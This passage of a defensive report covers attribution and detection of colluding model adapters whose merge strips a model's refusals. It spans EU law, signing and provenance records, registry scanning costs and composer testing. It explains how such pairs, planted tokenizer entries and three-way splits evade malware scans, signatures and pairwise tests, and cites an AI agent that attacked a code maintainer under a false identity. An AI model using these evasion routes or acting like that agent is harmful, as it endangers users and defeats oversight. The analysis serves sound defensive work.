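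The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, which can include medical software. Article 25 requires a company that provides such a system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers who publish their components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The clinic firm therefore could not use this rule to demand training records from two hobbyists. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

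### The one-third rule and a merge

A company that changes somebody else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the basic test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it does if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown and the company can't estimate it, the threshold is instead a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

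A merge comes nowhere near this threshold. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each token, which gives:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

One third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. Merging two adapters of width 16 takes roughly 70 operations per weight, or about 5.6 × 10^11 in total, so the threshold is more than 400 billion times higher.

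A regulator might also count the computing power the contributors used to train their adapters. If each had trained on a billion tokens, which is a lot for an adapter, the two together would have used about 9.6 × 10^19 operations, or 1/2,500 of the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) advises companies to track successive changes, because small ones could add up to a new model. But even 40 successive fine-tunes on a billion tokens each would reach less than 1% of the threshold.

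The European Commission's FAQ does not mention merges, and it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. However, the one-third figure for computing power is only an indication, and Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, notes that the assessment is made case by case. A regulator could in principle decide that a merge had changed a model significantly even if the merge used little computing power.

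That argument would be difficult for a colluding pair. The capabilities of Ding's composed Llama model had hardly changed. It had lost most of its refusals, but the Act ties systemic risk to the most advanced models, and an eight-billion-weight model is far too small to be one. A composer who removes most of a small model's refusals therefore probably does not become its provider.

A composer who did become a provider would usually have light duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that these duties cover only the modification, unless the original model has systemic risk. For a merge, documenting the modification should mean listing the components and coefficients. Such a list would be very useful to investigators, but few composers have to write one because of the one-third rule. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court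 of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for connected hardware and software. It does not apply to products covered by the EU's medical device rules, so it may not cover the clinic's chatbot. It could apply to a letter-writing phone app that contains a composed model.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to meet only the reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market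 when it took effect.

These reports could help with attribution because they establish when a manufacturer knew of a problem. But the duty to report a vulnerability depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. An attack such as Ding's has no trigger, so an ordinary user may receive a dangerous answer without any attacker taking part at that moment. The manufacturer might still have to report a severe security incident, which has the same first two deadlines.

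Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to take care that third-party components, including free ones, do not make the product insecure, and keep a machine-readable list of at least the main software components. The Act defines software as computer code, so it is debatable whether an adapter merged into a weight file belongs on the list.

A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component will have to tell whoever makes or maintains it. If two contributors colluded to create a vulnerability that exists only when their files are combined, each could answer that their own file has none, so the manufacturer would do best to notify both. Of the manufacturer's duties, testing the security of the whole product is the most likely to reveal the problem.

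The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards. These are organisations, such as software foundations, that give lasting support to open-source products intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in development. They cannot be fined. A separate article sets out their duties and, by the Act's wording, applies only from December 2027. An individual hobbyist is not a steward, and a registry does not supply a product to the market just by hosting it.

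### Risk that comes from interaction

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general weakness in rules like these. It examines the AI Act and British rules on online platforms, data protection and financial services. It argues that a regulated company may not know about a risk because its suppliers keep it confidential or don't know about it either, or because the risk arises only when several suppliers' technologies interact. The paper calls the result accountability fragmentation, in which several parties have each made a reasonable choice and none is fully to blame for the outcome.

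This is a good description of an accidental failure between two adapters. It fits a deliberate attack less well, because one person or group is fully to blame and the difficulty is finding the evidence.

Reed and colleagues also point out that regulation can reward ignorance. A company that monitors its AI closely produces evidence that it knew of a problem, while one that monitors little can plausibly deny knowing. The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act has this weakness because it starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of an exploited vulnerability. No-fault liability doesn't reward ignorance, because the clinic firm pays whether or not it knew.

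They propose several remedies while keeping the company that uses the AI primarily responsible. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose problems and give regulators access, as British financial rules already require for outsourced services. Regulators could also supervise important suppliers directly. The British Treasury can already designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the financial system. They also recommend that the parties exchange much more information and that reviewers see logs while a system is running and possibly have the power to suspend it.

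The first two remedies would work better for base models than for adapters. A bank can negotiate with a large AI company, but a composer who downloads a free adapter has nobody to negotiate with, and no treasury will designate a hobbyist. Live monitoring is more promising because it can detect a failure in the composed model without the contributors' help, though a small firm may not be able to afford it.

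In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, no amount of effort can hold anyone accountable, because nobody can answer for what happened and face the consequences. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that contribute to this, and found 17 of them in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked an open-source maintainer who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator.

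An attacker with a false registry account is in much the same position as that operator. But "no amount of effort" is too strong for most composed models, because the composer is usually a known company that can answer for its choices. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that accountability can become possible if the arrangement changes. Registries could verify contributors' identities, for example, although this would also exclude honest people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

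### Evidence in other countries

Suppose the clinic firm is in Germany, the registry is American, and the two contributors' accounts list no country. Jurisdiction is often the easier part of such a case. The American statute can cover computers abroad if their use affects American commerce. British courts need a significant link with the home country, and the Crown Prosecution Service says there could be one if the suspect, the target or a server that was used is located there.

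Investigators should first ask for the registry's account records to be preserved, since companies routinely delete old login data. Under the Budapest Convention, a country can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request for it. That request usually passes through government ministries and courts and can take many months.

Newer rules let investigators contact companies more directly. The Council of Europe opened a Second Additional Protocol to the Convention for signature on 12 May 2022. It lets police or prosecutors in one country that has joined ask a service provider in another for a subscriber's identity and contact details. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one EU country have also been able to send production orders directly to service providers in another. A provider normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency.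 An American registry that offers its services in the EU must have a representative there to receive these orders.

The subscriber record may contain only an invented name and a free email address. Investigators would then have to ask the email company for the IP addresses used to log in, and those might lead to a VPN, a service that hides a user's location. If each of these three companies had a 70% chance of still holding the necessary records, the chance that all three did would be about 34%. The last company might be in a country that does not cooperate.

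Differences between countries' criminal laws can also stop a case, because many countries extradite a suspect only for conduct that is a crime in both places. A contributor who supplied a working mathematics adapter with criminal intent might be guilty under section 3A of the British Act, but not in a country that requires the file itself to be designed mainly for crime.

Many honest contributors use pseudonyms, so using one is not evidence of guilt. But the British guidance treats sophisticated efforts to hide or fake an identity as relevant to whether a prosecution is in the public interest. Investigators may be able to link two pseudonymous accounts without learning who controls them. If both accounts always logged in from the same device, one person probably controlled them. The prosecutor would then know which of the four authorship cases applied, but still could not identify a defendant.

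## What signatures and provenance records prove

Model signing lets contributors and composers record facts that investigators would otherwise have to reconstruct after an incident. A valid signature shows that a particular key or account was used to sign an exact set of files. A composer can also sign a statement of what went into a merge. But attackers can sign files too, so a signed adapter may still be half of a pair designed to create a vulnerability when combined.

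### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works. Suppose the contributor of the Spanish adapter from the clinic example signs it:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the adapter's folder.
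2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key cannot produce new signatures.
4. It saves the signature in a separate file, with a certificate or key that identifies the signer.
5. Before loading the adapter, the composer checks that the signature is valid and comes from a signer they accept. The composer then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

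Verification fails if any listed file has changed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends verifying the model again just before loading it into memory.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through a model's accompanying templates and metadata files, which people often change after signing the weights. Signing and verifying the whole bundle would prevent that attack, but this is rare on open registries. These steps would not prevent the tokenizer attack described earlier, because that attacker publishes the altered vocabulary and could sign it.

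### Accounts, certificates and the public log

A signature helps with attribution only if investigators can connect the key to somebody. The OpenSSF format accepts several kinds of key. A company can use certificates from its own certificate system, and a hobbyist can use a self-signed certificate, in which the signer chooses the name. Investigators would need other evidence that the name is real.

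Sigstore, an open-source signing system, connects signatures to online accounts instead. The signer logs in to an existing account, such as one at GitHub. A certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key, which the signing program uses to sign the manifest. The signature also goes into a public transparency log called Rekor, where nobody can change or delete an old entry unnoticed. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that training programs do all this automatically when they save a model.

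The log gives investigators a date that doesn't depend on the registry. If the registry's copy of an adapter still matches the logged hash, nobody has replaced the file since that date. The entry has the same limit as an upload date, because an attacker could sign one half of a pair and keep the other half secret for months.

The log also doesn't record where the composer got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that someone can upload the same signed file to two registries, and both copies will have identical signatures. Investigators still need the composer's download records to know which registry to ask for account details.

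### Three kinds of signed claim

The Coalition for Secure AI divides signed claims into three kinds: integrity claims, which give a model's hash; provenance claims, which describe the process and inputs that produced the model; and claims about any other property, such as a test score. A signature on any of them proves who made the claim, but the reader must decide whether to believe the signer. If the claim turns out to be false, the reader can stop trusting the signer.

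The contributor of Ding's mathematics adapter could truthfully sign the file's hash, a statement that its base model is Llama3-8B, and a claim that the adapter made the model slightly safer on HarmBench. All of this describes the adapter used alone. Users need a score for both adapters together, and whoever combines them is best placed to measure and sign it.

A complete and honest provenance claim for Ding's adapters would list inputs that reveal the joint training and the harmful data. To hide the attack, someone would have to leave those inputs out or lie about them.

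### A signed record of a merge

An attestation for a merge is a provenance claim by the composer. For the clinic firm's chatbot, it could contain the following (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Merged weights | Hash 7c41… |
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, hash 90ae… |
| First component | Medical adapter, hash 3b7f…, coefficient 1.0 |
| Second component | Spanish adapter, hash e218…, coefficient 1.0 |
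| Tokenizer | From the base model, hash 55d0… |
| Method | Weighted sum, no trimming |
| Random seed | None needed for this method |
| Tool | Name, version and hash of the merging program |
| Computing environment | Processor type, compiler settings, number formats |
| Composer and date | The clinic firm's release account, 14 June |

A provenance record needs file hashes because a contributor can replace a file without changing its name. It needs the merge coefficients just as much. TrojanMerge had little effect at low strength, so an investigator who knows the components but not their coefficients can't tell whether to expect a failure.

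Ordinary software already has a similar kind of record. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes the provenance format of SLSA, a security framework, which records who or what built a program, the instructions and parameters, the environment, and the hashes of everything the program depends on. The OpenSSF model format reserves a section for custom fields, which could hold the details of a merge, but Maruseac and colleagues described support for that section as still to come.

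Some composers never create a merged file. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a deployed system may combine models, adapters and prompt templates while it runs. In that case, the composer could sign a log of which components were loaded, when, and at what strengths.

### Recomputing the merge

The clinic firm could sign this record even if it were false. It could leave out a third adapter, or alter the weights after merging and blame the two contributors. Anyone who has the listed files can check the record by repeating the merge and comparing the hash of the result with the signed one. If the hashes match, the weights contain nothing beyond what the listed files and settings produce.

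An ordinary computer can merge two adapters into an eight-billion-weight model in minutes. Repeating an adapter's training takes far more computing power, and the data may be private. Training also runs the model many thousands of times, so tiny rounding differences can build up.

Rounding can prevent an exact match even for simple arithmetic. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 + 0.006. Rounding after each operation gives 5.61 and then 5.62, while rounding only at the end gives 5.61. Compilers can generate code that uses either method, and a merge consists of many calculations of this form.

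Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured this problem for quantization, which is also a calculation on finished weights. They examined 198 popular repositories of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded the full computing environment, although 19 model cards named the software release. For 148 repositories, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so only the full record of the environment was missing.

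They then tried to reproduce eight files from four of these repositories. Only one matched when they used just the information in the model card. After they added the exact storage format of each table of weights and the right compiler setting for rounding, seven of the eight matched on one common type of processor and five on another.

An earlier step was much harder to repeat. Some quantization programs first run the model on sample text to estimate which weights matter most. Liu and Tsai repeated this step with the same model and text, but none of the 186 sets of values matched exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.0055%, but using their values instead of the originals changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights. This suggests why repeated training rarely reproduces a file exactly.

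A plain merge should be easier to reproduce than a quantized file because it doesn't involve a search for the best scaling values. Nobody seems to have measured how often reproducing a merge works. Apart from rounding, the likely obstacles are a missing seed for methods that drop changes at random, a deleted component, and differences in the file's metadata. The program Liu and Tsai used had written local file paths into the metadata, so they hashed the weights separately.

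A near match is weaker evidence than an exact one. In one set of tests, an attacker could have randomly altered up to about 0.2% of the weights and hidden the changes among ordinary rounding differences. Carefully chosen edits could also escape the statistical check. Composers should therefore record enough detail to make an exact match possible.

### Two signed adapters and a signed merge

Suppose account A signed the medical adapter on 12 January, account B signed the Spanish adapter on 3 June, and the clinic firm signed the merge on 14 June. All three signatures are valid, and an independent laboratory has reproduced the merge exactly.

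The first signature proves that somebody with access to account A approved those exact files, and the second proves the same for account B. The third proves that the clinic firm vouched for the merge record, and the laboratory's result shows that the record is accurate. These facts are the same in all four authorship cases:

| Who made the adapters | What the signatures add | What they leave open |
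|---|---|---|
| One author with two accounts | Each file's link to an account | Whether one person controls both accounts |
| Two authors by agreement | Each file's link to an account | Whether the authors agreed on anything |
| One attacker exploiting an unaware author | Proof that the medical adapter existed before 3 June | Whether its author knew about the later plan |
| Nobody intended the failure | Proof that nobody swapped the files afterwards | Whether the failure was really an accident |

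The signatures make it much harder for the contributors to falsely deny publishing the files, claim that the registry altered them, or say that the clinic firm secretly added something else. But an attacker with a colluding pair doesn't need these excuses and can admit to publishing a working adapter.

### Whether signing protects a contributor from liability

The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signing helps producers protect their models and manage lineage, which makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". This is true at most when somebody alters the Spanish adapter after publication and the altered copy causes harm. The contributor can then show that the harmful file is not the one they signed, which would be a good defence to a claim about the altered file.

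If nobody altered the adapter file, the signature helps the injured patient because it ties the contributor's account to one of the causes of her injury. Signing the adapter does not make a contributor who never tested it any less careless, and the European no-fault rules do not exempt signed files.

The same paper also lists accountability among the benefits of signing. It says that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and it recommends that producers add rigorous testing and validation. That advice is sound but hard to reconcile with immunity. A signature identifies a key and a set of files, and a court would need other evidence to decide whether the signer was careful or meant harm.

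### False names, stolen keys and false statements

An attacker can open a new email account, use it to sign one adapter, and never use it again. The signature will still be valid. Investigators can also ask the email provider for login records, but those may lead only to another false name.

Somebody can steal a long-lived private key and sign files as its owner, so a guilty contributor can claim that their key was stolen, which is difficult to disprove. With Sigstore, the contributor would have to claim that somebody had taken over their account at the time recorded in the log, and the account provider's records could support or contradict that.

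In the SolarWinds attack, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and the company then signed the result. The signatures were genuine, and customers who checked them learned only that the software had come from SolarWinds. The Coalition cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys, although the intruders didn't need the keys.

*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) measured a similar weakness in systems of several AI agents, where one agent extracts a task's requirements into a signed manifest and other agents act on it. Inserting a misleading line before the signing step raised the rate of unsafe results with one model from 11.1% to 63.9%. All 23 unsafe results came from manifests with a false requirement and a valid signature. A merge record has the same weakness if the composer enters false information, but other people can check it by repeating the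 merge.

False claims about training are harder to check. Suppose a contributor signs a statement that they trained an adapter only on school mathematics, and investigators later find harmful requests in the training files. The signature would make it hard for the contributor to disown the statement, though it would not have prevented the attack.

Many provenance records don't go back to the original model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a base-model tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models (29.6%), and a training-dataset tag on only 7.1%. A composer can sign a complete list of the components they downloaded without knowing how those components were made. If the medical adapter is a merge of two undeclared adapters, the composer's record will list one adapter instead of two. Investigators would then have to infer the missing lineage from the weights.

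### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) identifies SPDX, an international standard from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, as the two widely adopted formats. Both have begun to add details about AI, such as a model's datasets, licence and intended use. A list with these details is called an AI bill of materials.

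In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated an AI bill of materials for each of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Every bill had the fields CycloneDX requires, so all were formally valid. But information about limitations, safety risks and other AI-specific matters was often thin or missing. The program that generated the bills could only collect what the uploaders had already published.

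A bill of materials would help a registry find every merge that contains a component it now distrusts. It is less useful as evidence, because anyone can write one without signing it. It may also omit merge settings such as the coefficients. A signed merge record is better for attribution because it includes the settings, and others can test whether the listed components produce the merged weights. A composer can combine the two by signing the bill of materials and adding the merge settings.

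### Records of training and of individual answers

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records from the training data to each answer a model gives. Sharif submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but the IETF has not endorsed it. The March 2026 version expired on 2 October.

In Sharif's scheme, each record contains the hash of the one before it. The trainer signs a record of the data, then a record of the weights. If somebody quantizes the model, that step gets its own record. The deployer signs a record of the running model, and the system signs every answer together with hashes of the question and the weights. The clinic patient could use the signature on the answer to prove that the firm's composed model produced the dangerous dose, even if the firm has since replaced the model.

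The proposal does not handle merged models well. Each record follows only one earlier record, and there is no record type for a model with several parents. To record a merge, a composer would have to add a step that refers to the base and both adapters.

Its method for training data would be useful in an investigation. A contributor hashes every training document, combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and signs it. If they later hand over a copy of the data with the harmful examples removed, its final hash will not match the signed one. The method also lets a contributor prove that a particular document was in the data without revealing the rest, but to prove that harmful documents were absent, they would have to let somebody examine the whole set. A dishonest contributor could also have signed the hash of a clean dataset while training on another.

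Attested training is meant to close that last gap. It uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that signs a statement identifying the program it ran and the inputs it used. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines this hardware with public logs to record each stage of a model's development. The design accounts for dishonest registries, computing providers and producers, including producers who misstate what their model depends on, but it still requires trust in the hardware and in whoever runs the log.

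The paper tests the method by fine-tuning two models much smaller than a modern chatbot. It also cites earlier work in which protected hardware added less than 10% to the cost of fine-tuning Llama 2, so the method may be practical for adapters. The contributor would still need access to suitable machines, which many hobbyists don't have.

An attested training record could be an unaware author's best evidence. If it lists the base model, an ordinary training program and a mathematics dataset, and none of them contains the other adapter, it is very hard to believe that the two adapters were trained together. The record can remain confidential until a court or an independent expert needs it.

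A genuine training record does not completely clear the author. An attacker could train a legitimate mathematics adapter, with a genuine record, and then use a second account to build a style adapter that exploits it. Attackers can also choose harmless-looking data for its side effects, as the experiment with spoken recordings showed. As long as attested training is optional, an attacker can skip it and look like most other contributors.

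### How widely people sign models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs them just before publication. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature proves that NVIDIA published those files, but does not by itself prove that they match what Meta trained.

Signing at Kaggle, Google's platform for data scientists, is less clearly established. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a system in which Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and records the signature in Sigstore's public log. The uploader doesn't have to do anything extra. But the case study describes the system as both integrated into Kaggle and a prototype, and there is no clear public evidence that it now covers every upload.

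Hugging Face is the most important registry for adapters, but no recent figure seems to be available for how much of its content is signed. When OpenSSF released the first stable version of its signing software, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that users of Hugging Face and Kaggle had no indication that an uploaded model matched what its makers had trained. The later finding that open registries rarely sign whole bundles suggests that most adapters on Hugging Face still lack a complete signature.

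Signing a model brings little benefit if composers don't check the signature. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that checking signatures when a system downloads a model for use remains a manual step. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing a model in a separate pass after the download added up to 53% to the delivery time, but hashing it during the download added less than 0.1%, so hashing time is not a good reason to skip the check.

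Most ordinary software is also unsigned, even though it has had signing tools for much longer. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined almost 5.9 billion commits (recorded changes to source code) and found signatures on 17.59%. Those signatures come disproportionately from well-known and security-conscious developers. An attacker who leaves an adapter unsigned would therefore not stand out.

*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), based on interviews with 17 security practitioners, found that Sigstore made keys easier to manage, but problems with integration, privacy and company organisation still hindered adoption. Privacy is a particular concern for hobbyists, because a signature in a public log can permanently link an adapter to their email address.

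*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face, found that registry policy affected signing much more than news of attacks did. Requiring signatures increased the number of them, and good tools improved their quality. People who started signing tended to continue, so a registry that signs files automatically at upload could probably change habits faster than one that only publishes advice.

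## What registries and composers can check and record

Two validly signed adapters can still form an unsafe model, and the surest way to find out is to combine them and test the result. A registry can run such tests because it holds all the adapters, but it doesn't know which ones people will merge. Composers know what they have merged and can test it, though they see only their own models. Both can also keep records that help investigators later.

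### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware each time somebody commits a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The website marks each file as safe or infected and warns visitors if it finds an unsafe one. A file with no mark may not have been scanned yet, or its scan may have failed.

Other scans look for program code inside model files, such as those in pickle, the default format for weights in the widely used PyTorch software. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the site lists what each pickle file imports, so that users can notice imports that weights have no reason to need. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes a tool from the security company JFrog that analyses any code it finds, because some model files contain harmless code. Protect AI, another security company, reports in *4M Models Scanned* that its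 scanner examines the paths such code could take when it runs.

These scans are a reasonable defence against files like the roughly one hundred models with hidden code that researchers disclosed in 2024. A colluding adapter needs no program code, so it would pass them. None of these pages describes testing a model's answers to questions or testing two components together.

### The cost of testing every pair

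If a registry holds 10,000 adapters for one base model, they form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. If a GPU needs one minute to merge a pair and collect answers to 20 harmful requests, testing every pair takes about 833,000 GPU-hours. Testing a new adapter with the existing 10,000 takes about 167 more.

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the full pass costs about $1.7 million and testing each upload costs about $333. A large company could afford the full pass once, but 100 uploads a day would add $33,000 daily. Testing each adapter at both half and full strength would quadruple these costs.

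The same adapters form about 167 billion groups of three, which would take 2.8 billion GPU-hours to scan. An attacker who splits an attack over three adapters instead of two multiplies the registry's work by more than 3,300, and Ding's attack worked about as well with three. Scanning only the pairs is expensive but possible. Ding calls exhaustive scanning computationally intractable, which is true of scanning all possible groups, because their number has more than 3,000 digits.

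Real registries also wouldn't have to test every pair of adapters, because adapters for different base models usually can't be merged. Testing the 458,403 pairs in Liu, Je and colleagues' collection, for example, would take about 7,640 GPU-hours and cost about $15,000.

Twenty requests are enough for a first test if the failure is large. If the registry flags every pair that gives at least five harmful answers, it would miss a pair as harmful as Ding's on Llama3-8B (60.5% harmful answers) about one time in 3,700. It would wrongly flag a pair no worse than the base model (5.6%) about one time in 240, or about 1,900 false alarms among the 458,403 pairs. Retesting each of them with 200 requests would take ten minutes per pair, or about 320 GPU-hours in total.

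### Starting with the likeliest pairs

A registry can first test pairs of adapters that share a base model and are recommended together in a model card or example configuration, then pairs that the same people often download. An attacker who promotes a colluding pair would therefore lead the registry to test it early.

An attacker who exploits a popular adapter doesn't have to recommend the combination. To catch this attack, the registry could test each new adapter with the 200 most popular ones for the same base, which takes 3.3 GPU-hours instead of 167. Even if all of the roughly 210 Qwen derivatives that people upload each day were adapters for one base model, 29 GPUs running continuously could keep up.

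The registry would have to repeat the tests whenever a contributor replaced the file or edited the card, since an attacker could add the recommendation after the first test. It would also miss recommendations on outside forums unless somebody reported them. Pairs of obscure adapters would remain untested, although a failure in one of those pairs would probably affect fewer people.

### Testing many adapters at once

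Group testing could reduce the computing time needed to test every pair. The economist Robert Dorfman proposed the method in 1943 for screening army recruits. A laboratory mixes blood from several people and tests the mixture, and a negative result clears all of them. If a registry merged 20 adapters at once, one test would cover 190 pairs. Covering all 49,995,000 pairs would take at least 263,500 such merges, or about 4,400 GPU-hours instead of 833,000.

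Software testers use covering arrays to test every combination of settings for every pair of options in very few runs, but the method is impractical for thousands of adapters. If each adapter is an option that can be on or off, 17 runs are enough in theory for 10,000 adapters. However, 16 of those runs would each merge thousands of adapters, and no model would work after such a merge.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried either method on adapters, and there are good reasons to doubt that they would work well. Mixing in healthy blood cannot cure an infected sample or infect a healthy one. Merging in more adapters can hide a failure or create one, as the toy refusal score illustrates:

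- A colluding pair lowers the score from 10 to 2. If a third adapter in the group raises it by 4, the model scores 6 and refuses, so the test misses the pair.
- Twenty innocent adapters each lower the score by 0.3. Any two of them leave it at 9.4, but all twenty leave it at 4, so the group fails although every pair is safe.

In Ding's control experiment, adding the mathematics adapter sharply reduced the coding adapter's rate of harmful answers, which is a mild example of the first problem.

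Choosing how strongly to apply each adapter is also difficult. When Aharon and colleagues added just four adapters at full strength, the model's score on school mathematics fell by more than ten points, so adding twenty might produce nonsense, which a classifier could score as harmless. If the registry instead gave each adapter one twentieth of its strength, the colluding pair would lower the toy score by only 0.4. A failing group is also hard to narrow down, because splitting it in half may separate the two colluding adapters, and then both halves pass.

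Testing small groups may still be useful. Researchers could hide a known colluding pair in groups of three, four or six adapters and measure how often the failure still occurs. Until then, a registry could separately test the pairs in any group that fails, but it shouldn't take a pass as proof that a group's pairs are safe.

### What the composer can test

The composer avoids most of this testing because it needs to test only the model it has built. For the clinic firm, that means the merged model with the same coefficients, tokenizer and numerical precision as the version patients will use. At 20 requests a minute, the 400 HarmBench requests that Ma and colleagues used would take 20 minutes. The firm could also test the base model and each adapter separately, for a total of 80 minutes, and calculate whether the harm comes from the interaction. Jailbreak templates are worth adding because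 Ma and colleagues used them to find weaknesses that plain requests missed. The firm would need to test again after any change to a component or coefficient.

Some services let users switch adapters on and off. Ten adapters allow 1,024 combinations, which would take 17 GPU-hours to test at one minute each. Twenty allow more than a million, which would take about 17,500 GPU-hours. If the service let users load at most two of the twenty, only 211 combinations would be possible, and testing them all would take 3.5 GPU-hours.

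When a composer transplants a tokenizer, the usual software automatically accepts every new token from the donor model. Liu and colleagues describe a recipient-side audit, in which the composer quarantines the weights the software constructed for these tokens or tests them before deployment.

To run such a test, a registry or composer can send the transplanted model ordinary prompts and count how often each new token appears. A single set of answers covers all the new tokens, so the number of tests doesn't multiply as it does with pairs of adapters. If a planted token appears in half of all answers, the chance that none of ten randomly chosen answers contains it is about 1 in 1,000.

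The prompts should cover many subjects, because Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the composed model suppressed the planted token mainly on prompts similar to the fine-tuning data. If the clinic firm had fine-tuned its chatbot on medical dialogues and then tested it only with medical questions, it might have seen nothing wrong. Merging the model with a clean one left the planted weights intact, and the filters they tried, which look for a statistical oddity in the weights, also missed them. Testing the model's answers is therefore safer than relying on merging or filters.

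### Records that help investigators

A registry's most useful record is probably the full history of each file and model card, with times from the registry's own clock. Hugging Face stores repositories with git, a version-control program that lets owners rewrite their public history, so the registry would need a copy that owners can't change. The card's history shows when an owner added any recommendation to combine two adapters.

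Investigators also need files that contributors have deleted. Hugging Face advises the owner of an infected repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears safe again. Removing the file protects users, but a registry that kept no copy would lose evidence. A hash can identify a surviving copy, but investigators can't rebuild the merge from a hash alone.

Keeping deleted adapters would take little storage. Each of Ding's adapters has less than 0.5% as many weights as its base model, which means under 40 million for an eight-billion-weight model. An adapter of that size takes up about 80 MB, so 10,000 of them would need 800 GB and fit on a single disk. The same number of full checkpoints, at 16 GB each, would need 160 TB, so the registry might keep those for a shorter time.

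The registry should also keep account records, such as login addresses, recovery emails and payment cards, because they can link two accounts and only the registry and other service providers have them.

Finally, a registry could check each model's declared parents against its weights. The modelDNA scanner takes about two minutes per model on an ordinary computer, so 100 computers could check all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face in about 40 days. Bin Adil and Aamir argue that somebody should do this routinely, because past investigations have depended on volunteers. They cite Llama3-V, a project that outsiders showed in June 2024 to be largely a copy of another model.

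This check works for checkpoints and merged models but not for adapter files, which contain no base weights. For an adapter, a registry could instead attach it to its declared base and to similar models and see which one it improves most. This test might not distinguish between closely related versions such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

### Warning the people affected

After a harmful pair is discovered, the registry has to find the people who may have merged it, so it needs a record of which accounts downloaded each component, not just how many. Suppose its logs show 5,000 accounts downloaded the medical adapter, 3,000 downloaded the Spanish one, and 40 downloaded both. The registry should warn those 40 immediately and then the others, who may have obtained the second file elsewhere. It can also search for published models derived from both adapters.

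Such a recall will be incomplete because some people download files without logging in or get them from other sites, and a registry can't delete copies from their computers. Only the composer can replace a deployed model and tell its users, so composers need to keep a list of the components in each release.

The registry also has to decide whether to withdraw either adapter. Removing one would stop new downloads of the complete pair, but it might punish an unaware author. The registry could instead warn on both pages that the two are unsafe together, without accusing anyone. Merging programs could also check file hashes against a shared list of unsafe pairs. An attacker could evade this check by changing one weight and uploading the file again, but the list would still protect people who already have the original files.

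### Privacy, pseudonyms and false accusations

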